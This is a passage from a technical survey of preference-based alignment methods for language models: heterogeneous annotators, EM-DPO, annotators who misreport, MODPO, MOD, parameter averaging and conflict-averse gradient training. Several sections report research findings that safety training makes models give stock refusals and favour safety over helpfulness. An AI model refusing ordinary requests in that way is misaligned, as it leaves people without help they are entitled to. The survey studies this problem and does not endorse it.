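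Anonymous comparisons still limit how large each group can be. If 30 percent of people choose A over B, at most 30 percent can have A as their favorite. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF* (2025) uses bounds of this kind to estimate each group's share of the population.

### Two options or three

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2024), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, prove a more general version of the problem and offer a different solution. They assume that a person's reward is w · ψ(x, y), where ψ is a list of known features of the prompt and response and w is the person's weights on them. If half the population has weights w and the other half −w, every two-way comparison splits evenly, whatever w is. One answer per person is therefore not enough to determine the distribution of weights, even with infinitely many people.

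A single choice among three responses can. The result comes from a 2012 theorem by Fox and co-workers in econometrics, which says that only one distribution of weights fits the choices if all of the following hold:

- Each person picks a response with probability proportional to exp(w · ψ(x, y)).
- Each choice offers at least three responses.
- People's weights are independent of the features of the responses they see.
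- The features of each response vary over an open set that contains zero.
- Every moment m_l, the average of ‖w‖^l over the population, is finite, and Σ m_l^(−1/l) is infinite. This is the Carleman condition, which excludes distributions with very heavy tails but allows normal and uniform ones.

Offering a third option can help distinguish a split population from an indifferent one. Suppose A-lovers have rewards of 4 for A, 2 for a compromise C, and 0 for B, and B-lovers have the reverse. If the population is evenly split between the two groups, every two-way comparison is also even, as in Zhong and colleagues' example with two parties. But when people choose among all three options, the split population gives A and B 44 percent each and C only 12 percent, while indifferent people give each a third. C gets few votes because almost everyone prefers A or B to it.

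One three-way vote would not prove that the population is split, because people who all rated A and B equally and C lower could produce the same shares. But in a two-way comparison, those people would choose A over C 79 percent of the time, while the split population would do so half the time. The theorem therefore requires responses whose features vary widely. No finite collection of written responses covers an open set, so real data can only approximate that condition. The theorem also assumes infinitely many people and does not establish how many are enough in practice.

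Many two-way comparisons from each person would also be enough to learn that person's weights. Chidambaram and colleagues show that a person's choice probabilities determine their weights if the comparisons vary along every feature. This requires at least as many different comparisons as there are features, and a realistic reward model has thousands of features. One answer to each comparison also gives only a noisy estimate of the person's choice probability.

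### How many answers per person?

Some methods need only the average reward across people, but anonymous choices do not reveal that either (*Clone-Robust AI Alignment*, 2025; Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues, *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, 2025). Suppose 60 percent of people prefer B to A by 2 points of reward and 40 percent prefer A to B by 4 points. A has the higher average reward but wins only 46 percent of comparisons, because a choice shows little about how strongly someone prefers one option.

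The mix of responses in the comparison data can also change which response DPO ranks highest. Shirali and colleagues give an example with two equally common types of user and three responses, of which the second has the highest average reward. Raising the third response's share of the comparisons from 2 to 4 percent makes DPO rank the first response highest instead of the second, even with unlimited data.

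In *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, Aiyer and Shao (2026) work out how many times developers must repeat a comparison with the same person on the same task to rank options by average reward. The minimum number of repeats grows in proportion to log(1/Δ), where Δ is the smallest gap between two averages, so halving the gap adds a fixed number of repeats. The obvious method, which estimates each person's rewards within their known range and averages them, can need on the order of 1/Δ² repeats, so halving the gap would quadruple the number. It can need this many because cutting off estimates at the edge of the range biases them, and averaging over more people does not remove the bias.

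Public data fall well short of this. Aiyer and Shao note that a January 2024 dataset from LM Arena, a site where users compare chatbots, had 240,000 votes from about 90,000 users. That is an average of fewer than three votes per user, and nothing ensured that a user's votes concerned the same comparison.

With two answers from each user, Shirali and colleagues can approximately correct the DPO objective. If every type of user labels every pair, the researchers can find the right policy exactly, given enough data, but only with a loss that discards every pair on which the types disagree. They prove that no such direct loss can use the discarded pairs. The loss discards the most data where groups conflict most. In the example with A-lovers and B-lovers, the two types would agree on A against B only 3.5 percent of the time. Training a separate reward model for each type avoids discarding these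 pairs but takes more computation and storage.

### Finding groups while training

EM-DPO, the training method of Chidambaram and colleagues, looks for hidden groups of annotators and trains a policy for each. It adapts expectation–maximization, a standard way to fit a model when some data are missing, by treating each annotator's group as the missing data.

1. Choose a number of types K, and start one policy for each type from the reference policy. Assume that all types are equally common.
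2. For each annotator, calculate how likely each type is. Multiply the type's estimated share of the population by the probabilities that its policy gives to the annotator's choices, using DPO's implicit reward. Then scale the results to add up to 1.
3. Set each type's share to the average of these probabilities over all annotators.
4. Train each policy with the DPO loss, weighting every annotator's comparisons by the probability that the annotator belongs to that type.
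5. Repeat steps 2 to 4.

Suppose there are two equally common types of annotator, and each of one annotator's choices has a probability of 0.7 under the first type's policy and 0.4 under the second's. After one choice, the annotator has a 64 percent chance of being the first type. After three choices, the chance is 84 percent, because 0.7³ is more than five times 0.4³. The method therefore works better when each person answers several questions.

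If the policies start out identical, step 2 gives every type the same probability and the policies stay identical. Chidambaram and colleagues avoid this by starting from groups found with K-means, a simple clustering method, but they warn that the result can depend on the starting point. They also assume that an annotator's type is unrelated to which prompts the annotator sees.

### Combining the groups' policies

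EM-DPO produces K policies, which is enough if developers know a user's type. If they don't, a second algorithm trains a single policy to minimize the largest regret of any group, plus a KL penalty. A group's regret is the expected reward it would get from its own best policy minus what it gets from the single policy.

Regret avoids the zero-point problem from the previous section. Raising all of a group's rewards by 0.5 adds 0.5 to both terms, so their difference stays the same. With responses A, B and C worth (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.4, 0.4), the even split of A and B leaves each group with a regret of 0.5, and it remains the best policy wherever the zero points are. The scale of the rewards still matters, since doubling the second group's rewards would change the best mixture to one-third A and two-thirds B.

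The algorithm weights comparisons by group, trains on them for a few batches, measures each group's regret, and then gives more weight to groups with more regret. It resembles the worst-group training that a later section describes, but with inferred groups instead of known ones. A version that needs less compute keeps the K policies fixed and only sets how often to use each.

Chidambaram and colleagues tested both algorithms on simulated annotators. One test used survey answers from Britain, Indonesia, Mexico and Pakistan, with 1,500 simulated users for training and 32 questions each. EM-DPO predicted choices slightly better than ordinary DPO for Britain (71.0 against 68.1 percent) and Pakistan (76.7 against 75.4), but slightly worse for Indonesia and Mexico. The combined policy did more to reduce inequality, with a largest regret of 1.73, compared with 3.18 for ordinary DPO and 3.54 for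 picking among the groups' policies at random.

The other test had three synthetic personalities, two of them exact opposites, and each user answered once. Three-way choices raised EM-DPO's accuracy for the two opposed personalities from 52 and 55 percent to 58 percent each. That supports the theory, but accuracy reached 76 and 77 percent when training used the true labels and plenty of data. The largest regret fell only from 4.14 with ordinary DPO to 3.44.

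*Mix- and MoE-DPO* (Bohne, Polak and colleagues, 2025) also trains a mixture of DPO policies, but infers a type for each comparison instead of each person. In the example above, it would stop at 64 percent for each choice because it does not combine one person's answers. Using information about the user to choose the mixture can partly make up for this. *MixDPO* (2026) keeps one policy and replaces DPO's fixed β with a distribution, so some choices can express stronger preferences than others. If all the strengths are positive, it cannot represent people who want opposite things.

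### Sharing data between annotators

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) uses comparisons labeled with the annotator's ID. Its main approach gives each person a separate reward but builds all the rewards from the same k learned features, as Zhong and colleagues do for parties. Each person's own comparisons then determine only k weights.

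If a language model represents each response with 4,096 numbers, separate linear rewards for 1,000 annotators would need about 4.1 million parameters. If 10 shared features are enough, the total drops to about 51,000.

Park and colleagues prove a bound on how much expected reward each person loses compared with that person's best policy. For linear features and n comparisons per person, the bound shrinks in proportion to 1/√n. Adding people improves the features, but a term of order k/√n remains because each person's k weights still depend on that person's answers. They also prove that no method can do better than order √(k/n) in the worst case. A new user can reuse the features and needs data only for the weights.

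The proof assumes that the shared features can express everyone's true reward, that the data cover the responses the best policy gives, and that people's weights vary in all k directions. If nobody in the data cares about a feature, the method cannot learn it for a later user who does. The constants in the bound also grow exponentially with the range of the rewards.

A second approach sorts people into K clusters and learns one reward for each, assigning every person to the reward that best fits their choices. Using more clusters fits people more closely but leaves less data for each cluster. The guarantee is weaker here because the part of the error due to limited data shrinks roughly as n^(−1/4), where n is the number of comparisons per person. Halving that part therefore takes 16 times as many comparisons per person instead of 4.

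Park and colleagues tested these methods on summaries of Reddit posts, using the five most active annotators and 5,373 comparisons from each. With the LLaMA3 8B model, both personal and clustered rewards predicted choices significantly better than a single reward. Each annotator made about 2,000 times as many comparisons as the average LM Arena user, so the test provides little evidence of how the methods would perform with so few comparisons per person.

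For a single common policy, Park and colleagues combine the N people's rewards for each response with the formula (1/a) · log((1/N) Σ exp(a · rᵢ)). This approaches the average as a approaches 0 and the minimum as a goes to minus infinity. With a = −1, responses A and B from the earlier example score 0.38 and C scores 0.40, so the compromise, C, ranks first. The guaranteed error bound again shrinks as 1/√n. Adding the same constant to everyone's rewards doesn't change the ranking, but adding it to only one person's rewards can, so the zero-point problem remains.

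### Annotators who misreport

A rule that protects the worst-off also gives people a reason to exaggerate. Park and colleagues show this with annotators who report how much they favor each of two answers as a pair of probabilities. The rule takes the lowest probability that anyone reports for each answer and rescales the two numbers to add up to 1. Suppose one annotator's true opinion is (0.6, 0.4) and everyone else's is (0.2, 0.8). If everyone reports honestly, the lowest values are 0.2 and 0.4, which rescale to (1/3, 2/3). If the first annotator reports (13/15, 2/15), the lowest values are 0.2 and 2/15, which rescale to that annotator's true opinion, (0.6, 0.4).

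This works no matter how many other annotators there are. Under a simple average of ten people, the same lie would move the first answer's share by less than 3 percentage points.

Park and colleagues' remedy is to charge each annotator for their effect on everyone else, as in a Vickrey–Clarke–Groves auction. The rule chooses the result with the smallest total distance from all the reports. Each annotator then pays the other annotators' total distance from that result, minus the smallest total distance those others could have had without that annotator. They prove that reporting honestly is then each annotator's best strategy, whatever the others report, and that the result maximizes total welfare.

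Suppose three annotators favor an answer by 0.6, 0.2 and 0.2, and distance means the squared difference, so the rule takes the average. If the first annotator reports honestly, the result is 0.33 and the annotator's total loss is 0.107, with 0.071 from the distance and 0.036 from the payment. Reporting 1 instead moves the result to 0.47 and cuts the distance to 0.018, but it raises the payment to 0.142 and the total loss to 0.160.

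The proof assumes that annotators care only about their payment and how far the result is from their own preference, and that developers know how to measure that distance in money. Developers would have to charge annotators, whom they normally pay. Park and colleagues suggest that companies could adjust the pay or governments could use taxes. The payments do not stop annotators from misreporting together. If two annotators favor the answer by 0.6 and a third by 0.2, each of the first two loses 0.027 when everyone reports honestly. If those two both report 0.8, the result is exactly the 0.6 they want and each loses 0.020.

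## Training with fixed weights

Once developers have comparisons and a weight for each objective, they must decide what the weights multiply. They can take a weighted sum of the objectives' DPO losses, take a weighted sum of the rewards, or train one policy per objective and combine the policies afterwards using the weights. These methods have similar formulas but can produce different policies even with unlimited data. For all three, good weights are hard to know in advance, as discussed earlier.

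### Adding the losses

The most direct method computes a DPO loss on each objective's comparisons and minimizes the weighted sum, Σ wᵢ L_DPO(π; Dᵢ), where Dᵢ is the dataset for objective i. Huang, Lin and colleagues (2026) point out in *Explaining and Breaking the Safety-Helpfulness Ceiling via Preference Dimensional Expansion* that mixing a helpfulness dataset with a safety dataset has the same effect, with each dataset's share of the mixture acting as its weight.

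For example, suppose a prompt has two responses and the two objectives have equal weights. The first response scores 4 points higher than the second on objective 1 and 1 point lower on objective 2. Under the Bradley–Terry model, people judging objective 1 choose the first response 98.2 percent of the time, and people judging objective 2 choose it 26.9 percent of the time.

The DPO loss is lowest when the policy's implied choice probability matches the rate in the data. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) proves more generally that, among the rewards a policy can express, DPO finds the one whose choice probabilities are closest to the true ones in KL divergence, weighting each pair by how often it appears. Adding two losses with equal weights is like pooling equal numbers of choices, so the policy matches the average probability, 62.5 percent. Adding the rewards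 instead gives a margin of ½ · 4 − ½ · 1 = 1.5.

| | Objective 1 | Objective 2 | Losses added | Rewards added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of choosing the first response | 98.2% | 26.9% | 62.5% | 81.8% |
| Reward margin (log-odds) | +4 | −1 | +0.51 | +1.5 |

Adding losses averages probabilities, while adding rewards averages log-odds. If the reference policy produces the two responses equally often and β = 0.5, the trained policy favors the first response by about 3 to 1 when developers add the losses and by 20 to 1 when they add the rewards.

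The two methods nearly agree when the margins are small. With margins of +0.4 and −0.1, adding losses gives a combined margin of 0.148 and adding rewards gives 0.150. They differ more when one objective has a strong preference, because a probability cannot exceed 100 percent. If the margin on objective 1 rises from 4 to 8, the sum of rewards rises from 1.5 to 3.5, but the margin from adding losses rises only from 0.51 to 0.55 and stays at about 0.55 however large the margin on objective 1 becomes. The methods can also rank the responses differently. With the original margins of +4 and −1 and weights of 0.3 and 0.7, adding rewards favors the first response by 0.5, while adding losses slightly favors the second.

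A cap on each objective's influence may help when large margins are unreliable, but a developer who wants the highest weighted reward should not add the losses together. The same arithmetic applies to groups of people, for whom Shirali and colleagues conclude that a weighted sum of rewards, possibly plus a constant, is the only universal combination that gives a well-defined training problem.

Many datasets have only one label per objective for each pair, which hides how strong the preference is. If the two labels conflict, the best margin is log(w₁/w₂), whatever the true rewards are. This is 1.39 with weights of 0.8 and 0.2, and zero with equal weights. The two losses on such a pair, −log σ(m) and −log σ(−m), push the margin m in opposite directions, but their sum still has a minimum. *Self-Improvement Towards Pareto Optimality* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes them as exact negatives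 of each other, which is not quite right because both are positive for any m.

The effect of the weights is also hard to predict when the datasets have no prompts in common. A sufficiently flexible policy could then fit every pair according to the one objective that has a label for it, and the weights would not change the best solution. A real network has to generalize between prompts, so the weights do have an effect, but it cannot be predicted from the formula. Huang and colleagues observe that models often learn to give uninformative stock refusals from safety data, which makes them less helpful.

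### Adding the rewards with MODPO

Multi-objective RLHF, the older way to maximize a weighted reward, trains a reward model for each objective, adds up their weighted scores and runs reinforcement learning on the total. Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) showed in *Beyond One-Preference-Fits-All Alignment* how to reach the same optimum without reinforcement learning. Their method, multi-objective direct preference optimization (MODPO), extends the derivation of DPO.

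1. Start from the weighted reward, Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y). As in DPO, the best policy π for it satisfies Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y) = β log(π(y | x) / π_ref(y | x)) + β log Z(x).
2. Choose one objective, k, that has comparison data and a weight above zero. Solve for its reward: r_k = (1/w_k) · [β log(π / π_ref) + β log Z(x) − Σ_{i≠k} wᵢ rᵢ].
3. Put this into the Bradley–Terry model for the comparisons on objective k. As in DPO, Z(x) cancels.
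4. Replace the other objectives' true rewards with estimates r̂ᵢ, and fit the policy π_θ to objective k's comparisons by minimizing

−log σ((1/w_k) · [β log(π_θ(y_w | x) / π_ref(y_w | x)) − β log(π_θ(y_l | x) / π_ref(y_l | x)) − m]),

where m = Σ_{i≠k} wᵢ (r̂ᵢ(x, y_w) − r̂ᵢ(x, y_l)).

The new margin term m measures how much higher the chosen response scores than the rejected one on the other objectives. The larger m is, the more strongly the policy has to prefer the chosen response to reach the same loss. If the rejected response scores higher on those objectives, m is negative and a weaker preference is enough.

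In the example, if k is objective 1 and the first response wins, m = ½ · (−1) = −0.5. The expression inside σ is then 2(M + 0.5), where M is the policy's implicit reward margin. It must equal 4 to match the choices people made, so M = 1.5, the same as the weighted sum of the rewards. Training on objective 2's comparisons gives 2(M − 2) = −1, so M is again 1.5. With exact rewards and enough data, it therefore doesn't matter which objective supplies the comparisons. Zhou and colleagues tried both orders for helpfulness and harmlessness, and neither was consistently better.

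MODPO also avoids the problem with separate datasets, because every pair in objective k's data gets an estimated reward on every other objective. But those estimates have to be accurate for responses from a different dataset. In the example, a 1-point error in objective 2's estimated margin changes the policy's margin by 0.5.

### Why papers disagree about whether MODPO is reward-free

Xiong and Singh call MODPO a "reward-free alternative" to multi-objective RLHF, while Chen and colleagues list it as not reward-free. *Decoding-Time Language Model Alignment with Multiple Objectives* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2024) describes MODPO as free of reward models in the text but marks it as needing them in a comparison table.

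MODPO needs no reward model for objective k, because the policy plays that role, as in DPO. Its margin term, however, requires a reward for every other objective. With two objectives, MODPO needs one reward model instead of two. Zhou and colleagues claim only that the method is free of reinforcement learning.

Part of the confusion may come from how they obtained the other reward. In their safety experiments, they first trained a policy on harmlessness with DPO and then used its implicit reward, β log(π_harmless / π_ref), in the margin term. The method therefore computed a reward for each response without using a network that outputs a single number. In their question-answering experiments, they used ordinary public reward models.

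MODPO also has a version for problems where no objective has comparison data. Developers label pairs at random and put the full weighted reward into the margin term. The random labels favor neither response, so the reward models alone determine the policy. No version of MODPO is reward-free in the stronger sense, because the method assumes that rewards exist and that fixed weights can combine them.

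MODPO needs a new policy for each set of weights, but developers can train the reward models once and reuse them because the weights only multiply the estimated rewards. This contradicts Chen and colleagues, who also write that MODPO needs separate reward models for different weights.

### Multiplying policies with MOD

Training a new policy for every set of weights is expensive. Shi and colleagues' method, multi-objective decoding (MOD), trains one policy per objective and combines their predictions when the model answers. The rule follows from the earlier formula for the best policy under a KL penalty, in which πᵢ(y | x) is proportional to π_ref(y | x) · exp(rᵢ(x, y)/β). Raise each policy to the power of its weight and multiply:

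Π πᵢ(y | x)^wᵢ ∝ π_ref(y | x)^(Σ wᵢ) · exp(Σ wᵢ rᵢ(x, y)/β).

If the weights add up to 1, the right-hand side is the best policy for the weighted reward, apart from the constant that makes its probabilities add up to 1.

The earlier example, with a full answer A, a refusal B and a vague answer C, illustrates the rule. With β = 0.1 and a reference policy that gives each response a third of the time, the helpfulness policy gives A 99.7 percent of the time, and the harmlessness policy gives B 99.7 percent of the time. Both policies give C about 0.25 percent of the time. Multiplying the square roots of their probabilities for each response and rescaling yields 42 percent each for A and B and 16 percent for C, the same policy that equal weights produced earlier. Averaging the two policies' probabilities would leave C at about 0.25 percent.

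The proof needs four conditions:

- *The weights add up to 1.* If both weights were 1, the reference policy would count twice. Multiplying by π_ref^(1 − Σ wᵢ) corrects this.
- *Every policy has the same reference policy.* Otherwise the combined policy stays close to a blend of the different references.
- *Every policy has the same β.* If the helpfulness policy used β = 0.1 and the harmlessness policy β = 0.2, nominally equal weights would really be two-thirds and one-third.
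- *Every policy is the exact optimum for its reward.*

Shi and colleagues also bound how far the combined policy falls short when the last condition fails. If each policy's log-probability is within L of the exact value for every response, the shortfall is at most 2 · exp(C) · L, where C limits how far the policies are from the reference. The product rule gives a simpler bound. The combined log-probabilities are wrong by at most 2L, so the reward minus the KL penalty is at most 2βL below its best value. This bound may still be large for long responses, since an error of 0.01 per token can add up to 5 over 500 tokens.

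The KL penalty is essential here because without it, the helpfulness policy would always give A and the harmlessness policy would always give B, and one couldn't tell from either policy whether C was a good compromise. Shi and colleagues prove that some other penalties also work, but that total variation and chi-squared divergence do not, because they can let a policy's probabilities fall to zero.

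In practice, MOD builds a response one token at a time, usually picking the token with the highest product, because there are too many possible responses to compute the product for each one. This can miss differences between the policies that appear later in the response. Suppose two equally weighted policies each begin with word a half the time and word b half the time. After a they continue identically, but after b one continues with x 99 percent of the time and the other with y 99 percent of the time. Responses sampled from the exact product would begin with a 83 percent of the time, because the policies differ so much after b. Multiplying only the probabilities of the first word leaves a and b tied.

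Weights can also be negative, as long as they add up to 1. Shi and colleagues gave a helpfulness policy a weight of 5 and a harmlessness policy a weight of −4. The harmlessness score was −14.9, compared with −8.3 for the helpfulness policy alone. A policy trained to avoid harm can therefore be used to make responses more harmful, which matters if a developer releases the separate policies.

### Averaging parameters with rewarded soups

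Running several models for every token is slow. In *Rewarded soups*, Rame, Couairon and colleagues (2023) instead average the models' parameters, θ = Σ λᵢ θᵢ, which gives a single network the same size as each of them. They start all the models from the same pretrained network, train each on its own reward, and choose the mixing coefficients λᵢ by testing several sets on held-out examples.

Averaging parameters has no exact justification like the product rule, because a network's output is not a linear function of its parameters. Rame and colleagues instead adopt the working hypotheses that the averaged network scores at least as high on each reward as the original networks do on average, and that the set of averaged networks covers the Pareto-optimal trade-offs. They prove that both approximately hold when each reward is a quadratic function of the parameters and the curvatures are aligned.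 This is plausible if training changes the parameters only a little.

Shi and colleagues prove that, under a KL penalty, the second hypothesis fails for some networks and rewards, because no average of the parameters gives the best policy for the weighted reward. They also show how averaging can fail in an attention layer. Reversing the signs of both the query and key matrices leaves the layer's output unchanged, because only their product matters, but averaging the altered layer equally with the original makes both matrices zero. Training from a common starting point makes such a mismatch unlikely but doesn't rule it out. If the models differ only in a final linear layer, averaging their parameters is the same as averaging their token scores, so it gives the same result as MOD.

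The methods also differ in cost. The table assumes that a developer wants to compare 11 settings of the weights for two objectives.

| Method | Policies to train | Models to run when answering | Exact for the weighted reward? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summed DPO losses | 11 | 1 | No |
| MODPO | 11 | 1 | Yes, with exact rewards and enough data |
| MOD | 2 | 2 | Yes for whole responses, but not token by token |
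| Rewarded soups | 2 | 1 | No |

### Adaptive weights in AMoPO

Liu, Ruan and colleagues (2025), in *AMoPO*, keep the weighted sum of losses but let the weights change during training. They also drop the reference policy. Their implicit reward is β times the average log-probability per token, and each objective k has its own version of the prompt, xₖ, which names the quality and gives its score. The loss is

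−Σ αₖ log σ((β/|y_w|) log π(y_w | xₖ) − (β/|y_l|) log π(y_l | xₖ)),

where |y| is the number of tokens in a response. To set the weights, the algorithm computes the mean and variance of the token probabilities under each prompt, draws a number from a normal distribution with that mean and variance, and applies a softmax so that the weights are positive and add up to 1.

Chen and colleagues call AMoPO reward-free, which is true in the weaker sense that it trains no reward model for any objective. However, it has no KL penalty, so the link to the weighted reward can't be derived.

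The weights favor qualities on which the model is already confident, not those on which it does worst. They also vary less than the word "adaptive" suggests. For example, mean token probabilities of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5 would give typical weights of about 39, 32 and 29 percent.

Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5 models on helpfulness, correctness and instruction following. With adaptive weights, the 14B model beat GPT-4's answers on the AlpacaEval 2 benchmark 63.9 percent of the time, as judged by GPT-4o, compared with 55.7 percent for MODPO. Equal fixed weights reached 63.6 percent, so most of that gain did not come from the adaptive weights. Adaptive weights helped the 32B model more, raising its win rate from 65.3 to 69.3 percent, but they slightly hurt the 7B model on the Arena-Hard benchmark. The experiment is also a weak test of how the method handles conflicting objectives, because the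 three qualities improved together during training and the algorithm treats the same response as the better one under all three prompts.

### What the experiments found

In the first experiments, Rame and colleagues trained LLaMA-7B, a model now several generations old, to summarize text with two reward models, one for completeness and one for factual accuracy. They used hypervolume to compare parameter averaging with multi-objective RLHF. Hypervolume here measures the gap to an ideal point, so lower is better. Averaging scored 0.367 on news articles and 1.176 on Reddit posts, while multi-objective RLHF scored 0.340 and 1.186. Averaging therefore did about as well with two training runs as multi-objective RLHF did with a separate run for each set of weights.

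Zhou and colleagues compared MODPO with multi-objective RLHF on a 7B model, using 10,000 comparisons from BeaverTails, a dataset with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. When two known reward models supplied the labels, MODPO did at least as well overall, although RLHF was slightly better on harmlessness. They suggest this is because reinforcement learning easily learns to refuse. MODPO also did better than summing DPO losses or averaging the parameters of DPO models. Training each model took 4.0 GPU hours with MODPO and 13.8 with RLHF. In a second task, answering questions from a given text, some models with a high weight on accuracy or completeness learned to copy passages. All the evaluations used automatic judges.

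Shi and colleagues found that MOD beat parameter averaging by 12.8 percent in overall reward when they weighted helpfulness, harmlessness and humor equally. MOD did worse than multi-objective RLHF on the trade-off between harmlessness and humor, and slightly worse than MODPO on safety. They also combined a 7B coding model with two 13B models, a case the proof does not cover. With weights of 0.75, 0.1 and 0.15, the combination scored 45.1 on coding, compared with 41.7 for the coding model alone, and was much better at mathematics. With equal weights, it scored 22.0 on coding, lower than any of the three models alone.

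In a later comparison, Li and colleagues found that MODPO generally did better than summed losses and averaged DPO parameters, but that MOD did better than all three. When they raised the share of training pairs on which the objectives' labels conflicted, both MODPO and parameter averaging got worse. At 90 percent, averaging was hardly better than no preference training, probably because the two policies had learned nearly opposite changes that canceled out. In the full BeaverTails data, 54 percent of pairs conflict. Removing conflicts, however, meant that changing the weights made less difference to the resulting policy.

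*PEO* (2025) reports a similar weakness in parameter averaging with the Gemma-2B model. Every blend of a helpful policy and a harmless one was worse on at least one quality than the policy trained for that quality alone.

MODPO has also scored lower than newer methods. With Mistral-7B, *Multi-Objective Reward and Preference Optimization* (2025) reports normalized rewards of 0.41 for helpfulness and 0.39 for harmlessness for MODPO, compared with 0.48 and 0.47 for PARM. With Llama 3.1 8B, *Multi-Objective Preference Optimization* (2025) reports 0.32 and 0.33 for MODPO on one pair of objectives, compared with 0.48 and 0.46 for its proposed method.

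Mixing datasets still tends to favor safety over helpfulness. Huang and colleagues trained a Llama 3 model on safety and helpfulness prompts together, using the model's own responses and preferring safe ones. The model was harmless 99.5 percent of the time, but its win rate for helpfulness was 54 percent, compared with 68 percent after training on helpfulness alone. Sampling 64 responses per prompt instead of 16 made little difference. They attribute the imbalance to the prompts, since a purely harmful request leaves little room for a helpful answer. They report an average gain of 4.6 percent from rewriting prompts to combine both kinds of request.

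Chen and colleagues found in 2026 that, when the weights were unequal, AMoPO and summed losses generally improved the objective with the larger weight but made the other worse. They address this by correcting the gradients during training.

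## Handling conflict during training

Researchers have tried two ways to handle objectives that pull the policy in opposite directions. The first keeps the fixed weights but corrects the direction of each training step. The second replaces the weights with a minimum level for every objective except one.

### Steps that help every objective

A model learns by taking small steps against the gradient of its loss, the direction in which the loss rises fastest. With several objectives, each loss has its own gradient gᵢ. A step of −ηd, where η is a small learning rate, lowers loss i by about η(gᵢ · d). The step therefore helps objective i if gᵢ · d is positive.

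Suppose the network has only two parameters, the gradients of losses 1 and 2 are g₁ = (1, 0) and g₂ = (−1, 1), and the weights are 0.8 and 0.2. The weighted gradient is (0.6, 0.2). Its dot products with g₁ and g₂ are 0.6 and −0.4, so a small step against it lowers loss 1 and raises loss 2. A small step against (1, 2) would lower both losses, because its dot product with each gradient is 1.

A point is Pareto critical if no direction lowers every loss. Equivalently, some weighted average of the gradients, with nonnegative weights, is zero. With two objectives, this means the gradients point in exactly opposite directions or one of them is zero. If the data contained only one pair of responses, with contradictory labels, the gradients would always be opposite and every policy would be Pareto critical. Some directions improve both objectives because real data contain many pairs, and the relative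 sizes of the two gradients vary from pair to pair.

### Conflict-averse gradients and RACO

Conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad) dates from 2021 and was designed for networks that learn several tasks at once. It starts from the average gradient g₀ and looks nearby for the direction that does most for the objective that gains least:

maximize over d the smallest gᵢ · d, subject to ‖d − g₀‖ ≤ c‖g₀‖.

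The constant c (0 ≤ c < 1) limits how far the step can depart from g₀. When c = 0, the method is ordinary gradient descent.

Chen and colleagues adapt CAGrad to preference training in a method called RACO, short for Reward-free Alignment for Conflicting Objectives. It is reward-free in the weaker sense, since it trains no reward model but uses DPO losses. Each training step works as follows:

1. Draw a batch of comparisons.
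2. Compute the DPO loss for each objective and its gradient gᵢ.
3. Combine the gradients using the user's weights: g₀ = Σ wᵢgᵢ.
4. Find correction weights pᵢ, none negative and adding up to 1, that minimize G · g₀ + c‖g₀‖‖G‖, where G = Σ pᵢgᵢ. This is the CAGrad problem in another form, with one unknown per objective instead of one per network parameter. For two objectives, the quadratic formula solves it.
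5. Clip each correction weight to the user's weight: p̃ᵢ = min(pᵢ, wᵢ).
6. Form the clipped mixture G̃ = Σ p̃ᵢgᵢ.
7. Set the direction to g₀ + c‖g₀‖ · G̃/‖G̃‖, or to g₀ if G̃ is zero.
8. Subtract η times this direction from the network's parameters.

Step 5 is new. CAGrad puts most of its correction on whichever objective is doing worst, even if the user gave that objective little weight.

In the two-parameter example with c = 0.8, step 4 gives correction weights of about 0.22 and 0.78. Clipping leaves the first unchanged and cuts the second to 0.2. The table shows how much each loss falls per unit of learning rate.

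| Method | Direction | Fall in loss 1 | Fall in loss 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted gradient | (0.60, 0.20) | 0.60 | −0.40 |
| CAGrad with the user's weights | (0.31, 0.61) | 0.31 | 0.31 |
| RACO | (0.66, 0.70) | 0.66 | 0.05 |

CAGrad treats the objectives equally, while RACO improves objective 1 much more and only avoids making objective 2 worse. RACO's step is about 50 percent longer than the weighted gradient's, which explains part of the gain on objective 1.

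Clipping has no effect when step 4 puts all the correction on one objective. With c = 0.4, that objective is objective 2, so the weights are 0 and 1. Clipping changes them to 0 and 0.2, but step 7 rescales the mixture to a fixed length, so the direction stays the same as CAGrad's. Loss 2 still rises slightly, because the directions that would lower both losses are too far from g₀.

### What the theorems guarantee

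Chen and colleagues' convergence theorem concerns the ordinary weighted loss, L_w = Σ wᵢLᵢ. It assumes that the gradient of each Lᵢ changes by at most ℓᵢ times the distance moved, and it defines ℓ_w as Σ wᵢℓᵢ. If η is at most 1/ℓ_w and c is below 1, every limit point of training is a critical point of L_w, where its gradient is zero, and is also Pareto critical. Over the first T steps, starting from parameters θ₀, the smallest value of ‖∇L_w‖² is at most

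2L_w(θ₀) / (η(1 − c²)T).

The proof uses only the length of the correction, which is never more than c times the length of g₀. The correction cannot cancel g₀, so each step lowers L_w by at least (η/2)(1 − c²)‖g₀‖². Because the loss cannot fall below zero, the gradient must shrink to zero. A random correction of the same length would therefore have the same guarantee. Ordinary gradient descent (c = 0) has a better guarantee, because the bound is 2.8 times larger with c = 0.8.

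RACO therefore keeps the linear criterion. It can stop only where training on the summed losses could also stop. But it changes the path training takes and, because a neural network's loss has many critical points, may also change which of them training reaches.

Every critical point of a positively weighted loss is Pareto critical, so Pareto criticality adds little to being a critical point of such a loss. At that point the weighted sum of gradients, Σ wᵢgᵢ, is zero. A direction that lowered every loss would also lower their weighted sum, which is impossible to first order. The same holds if some weights are zero, so a model trained on helpfulness alone until the gradient of the helpfulness loss vanishes is Pareto critical, however harmful the model is.

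A small example from the paper illustrates the difference between the course of training and the point where it ends. Two objectives, with weights 0.05 and 0.95, disagree on both of two prompts. The last row of the table follows from the DPO loss, whose weighted sum has a single minimum in this example.

| | Loss 1 | Loss 2 | Weighted loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1.41 | 0.41 | 0.46 |
| Weighted gradient, 100 steps | 2.87 | 0.06 | 0.20 |
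| CAGrad, 100 steps | 1.77 | 0.19 | 0.27 |
| RACO, 100 steps | 2.19 | 0.12 | 0.22 |
| Minimum of the weighted loss | 3.00 | 0.05 | 0.20 |

CAGrad appears to protect objective 1, but it is only slower. With enough steps, all three methods end at the last row.

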